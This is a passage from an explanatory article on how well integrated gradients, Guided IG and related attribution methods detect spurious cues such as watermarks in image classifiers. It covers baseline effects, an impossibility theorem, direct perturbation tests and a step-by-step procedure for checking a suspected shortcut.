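Part of the effect probably comes from the baseline. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 meant dark and 0 meant bright. The pictures were the same and the classifiers did equally well. But for the two groups trained with watermarks, integrated gradients now gave the watermarked area less attribution than before the watermark was added.

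The experiments used the method's software defaults. If the default baseline was an array of zeros, which is common, it was black in the original experiment and white in the inverted one. Suppose the watermark brightens a pixel from 0.5 to 0.8. Its distance from a black baseline rises from 0.5 to 0.8, while its distance from a white baseline falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the slopes are equally steep, the pixel's attribution rises by 60% with the black baseline and falls by 60% with the white one. Guided IG would not remove this effect, because each pixel's total change from the baseline to the image is still the same.

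A second experiment, with 30,000 pictures of animals and vehicles, used overall brightness as the cue. When classifiers were trained on darkened animals and brightened vehicles, their scores fell from 0.97 to 0.64 on pictures where brightness no longer predicted the label. Yet for integrated gradients and most other methods, the share of attribution given to brightness depended mainly on the test picture's brightness and hardly at all on the training data.

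The classifiers in the second group may also have had a legitimate use for the watermark. Suppose pixel x1 shows the animal with the watermark on top, and pixel x2 shows the watermark alone. A good classifier can compute x1 − x2, which cancels the watermark. If the animal adds 1 to x1 and the watermark adds 0.5 to both pixels, the input is (1.5, 0.5) and the score is 1. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives x1 an attribution of 1.5 and x2 one of −0.5. These attributions are faithful, since the classifier does use x2, but the watermark is not a shortcut, because the same photograph without it would be (1, 0) and would still score 1.

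Clark and colleagues call such a feature a suppressor. But suppression cannot explain their main result, because nothing in the training of the classifiers that were given no watermarked images would have taught them to cancel a watermark.

The study tested only one type of network on small images, and it took absolute values of the attributions, discarding their signs. A signed comparison of the watermark's scores for "dog" and "cat", like the margins in the previous section, might separate the groups better, but nobody has reported that test for these classifiers.

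### The missing tests of Guided IG

| Test | Year | Planted feature | Path methods included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues | 2020 | Backgrounds | Integrated gradients, expected gradients |
| Adebayo and colleagues | 2022 | Tag, stripes, blur | Integrated gradients |
| Denain and Steinhardt | 2022 | Printed class number, backdoors | Integrated gradients |
| Yang and colleagues | 2024 | Backdoors | Integrated gradients and three variants |
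| Clark and colleagues | 2026 | Watermark, brightness | Integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP |

None of these tests included Guided IG. Its cleaner maps could make a planted cue easier to see, because less attribution falls on the rest of the picture, but they could also make a false alarm more convincing. A direct test would apply Guided IG to all three groups of classifiers, using the watermarked photographs, and check whether the training data explained more than 2% of the variation.

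### What a complete method cannot guarantee

A theorem suggests that a better path alone will not solve the problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers a user who wants to know how the score would respond if a feature changed within some range around its current value. For example, the user may ask whether the score depends on a watermark pixel at all. The user has to choose between two possible answers using only the attributions.

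The theorem makes four assumptions.

- **Completeness:** the same property that integrated gradients satisfies.
- **A weak form of linearity:** if the score is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature receives the attribution it would have received from its own function alone.
- **A distant baseline:** at least part of the baseline distribution lies outside the range the user is asking about.
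- **A flexible class of models:** the model can behave in any of the ways under consideration near the input and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size can do this.

Under these assumptions, no rule based on the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing. A rule's sensitivity is the rate at which it detects real dependence, and its specificity is the rate at which it clears features that have no effect. On the least favourable models, the two add up to at most 1, which random guessing also achieves.

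The proof constructs models that have the same attribution even though the correct answer differs between them. For example, if f has one feature, with baseline 0 and input 1, completeness makes its attribution f(1) − f(0), regardless of f's values between those points.

| Score f(x) | Attribution | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 |
| min(2x, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| max(−x, x − 1) | 0 | 1 |
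| 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attribution of 0 or 1 does not show whether the score responds to small changes. The plain gradient measures something different, and it correctly gives the score's response to very small changes here, although it failed to account for the rise from the baseline in the earlier example of saturation.

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss Guided IG, but their theorem appears to cover it. The theorem requires completeness, which Guided IG satisfies, and only the weak form of linearity. Guided IG breaks the full linearity axiom, but every path method satisfies the weak form because the choice of path matters only when features interact. The result also holds for attributions averaged over baselines.

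The theorem concerns the worst case, so attributions might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on three sets of small images, with ten networks for each. They changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range and tested whether attributions predicted which changes affected the output most. Integrated gradients and every other method they tried came close to random guessing on images, although plain gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than integrated gradients on tabular data. A single pixel rarely matters much in an image, so the experiment is weaker evidence about large regions such as a background.

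### Asking the classifier directly

A user who has a narrow question can change the feature and look at the score. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many trials this takes if the score can change by at most L times the change in the feature. To detect an effect of size ε within a range of width δ, they evaluate the classifier at n random points. The test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

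1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, an effect of 0.01 and a range of 0.05, each trial has a 40% chance of finding the effect. The probability that at least one of five trials finds it is 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92.

The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten watermark pixels, the same guarantee takes about 20,000 evaluations. Searching a whole photograph without a suspected feature in mind is therefore impractical, but someone who suspects a particular watermark needs only two evaluations, one of the picture with the watermark and one without it. Attribution maps can help people decide which features to test.

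### Cues that a single map does not show

An attribution map can miss the cue behind a mistake, because that cue may be in the training images but not in the image being explained. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) planted a red patch in training images of animals, and the classifier then often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. Tracing the prediction back to influential training images revealed the cause, since the patch was visible in them.

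Other recent work looks for patterns across many images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) adds up attributions within meaningful segments, such as "sky" or "road", and puts the scores in tables. In its tests, these tables exposed a shortcut that barely affected accuracy. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) address cues that people cannot see, such as those that let a network predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. They correlate attribution rankings to find regions linked to an attribute such as sex.

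Pooling maps works best when the cue stays in one place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises earlier audits for assuming a fixed location, and instead groups maps by recurring spatial patterns. Both approaches still need a control, because if watermarks attract attribution whether or not the model uses them, the average of a thousand maps will highlight them too.

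### Checking a suspected feature

The following procedure draws hypotheses from the attribution map and tests them on the classifier. The example is the image of a cow on sand, for which the classifier outputs a cow logit of 2.5 and a camel logit of 3.5.

1. **State a hypothesis that could fail.** The map suggests that the sand favours "camel" over "cow". If so, replacing the sand should raise the cow logit relative to the camel logit.
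2. **Repeat the map with other baselines and paths.** Use at least a black and a white baseline, and both the straight path and Guided IG. Drop the hypothesis, or treat it as weak, if the sand's margin changes sign. Agreement between the maps is not confirmation, because they can share the same bias towards bright or sharp-edged regions. If a classifier trained without the suspected cue is available, compare its maps as well.
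3. **Swap the region for something realistic.** Replace the sand with gravel from another photograph. As a control, also replace it with different sand, which involves the same editing but keeps the cue.
4. **Measure the change in the scores of both classes.** Suppose the gravel gives logits of 2.8 for cow and 1.3 for camel. The difference moves from −1.0 to 1.5, a change of 2.5. If the new sand changes it by only 0.1, the editing itself is not responsible.
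5. **Add the cue to other images.** Put sand behind 200 cows that the classifier labels correctly. If 120 of them become camels, the spurious score is 0.60.
6. **Test on real photographs where the cue and the label come apart.** Collect cows on sand and camels on grass, and report the accuracy for each combination separately.

Step 6 matters because an ordinary test set often contains the same spurious cue as the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes that average accuracy then overestimates how well the classifier will do elsewhere. Suppose the classifier is right on 97.5% of animals photographed on their usual background and 57.5% of those on the other background. If 95% of the test photographs show the usual background, overall accuracy is 95.5%, which hides the problem almost completely.

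If replacing a cue doesn't change the score, the classifier may still use that cue, because a second one, such as a palm tree next to the sand, may be sufficient on its own. The user then has to replace both. Overwriting pixels can also make a cue appear to matter when it doesn't. In the example of the cancelled watermark, setting x2 to 0 without changing x1 raises the score from 1 to 1.5, although a photograph taken without the watermark would still score 1. The edited image should therefore show what the scene would have looked like without the cue.
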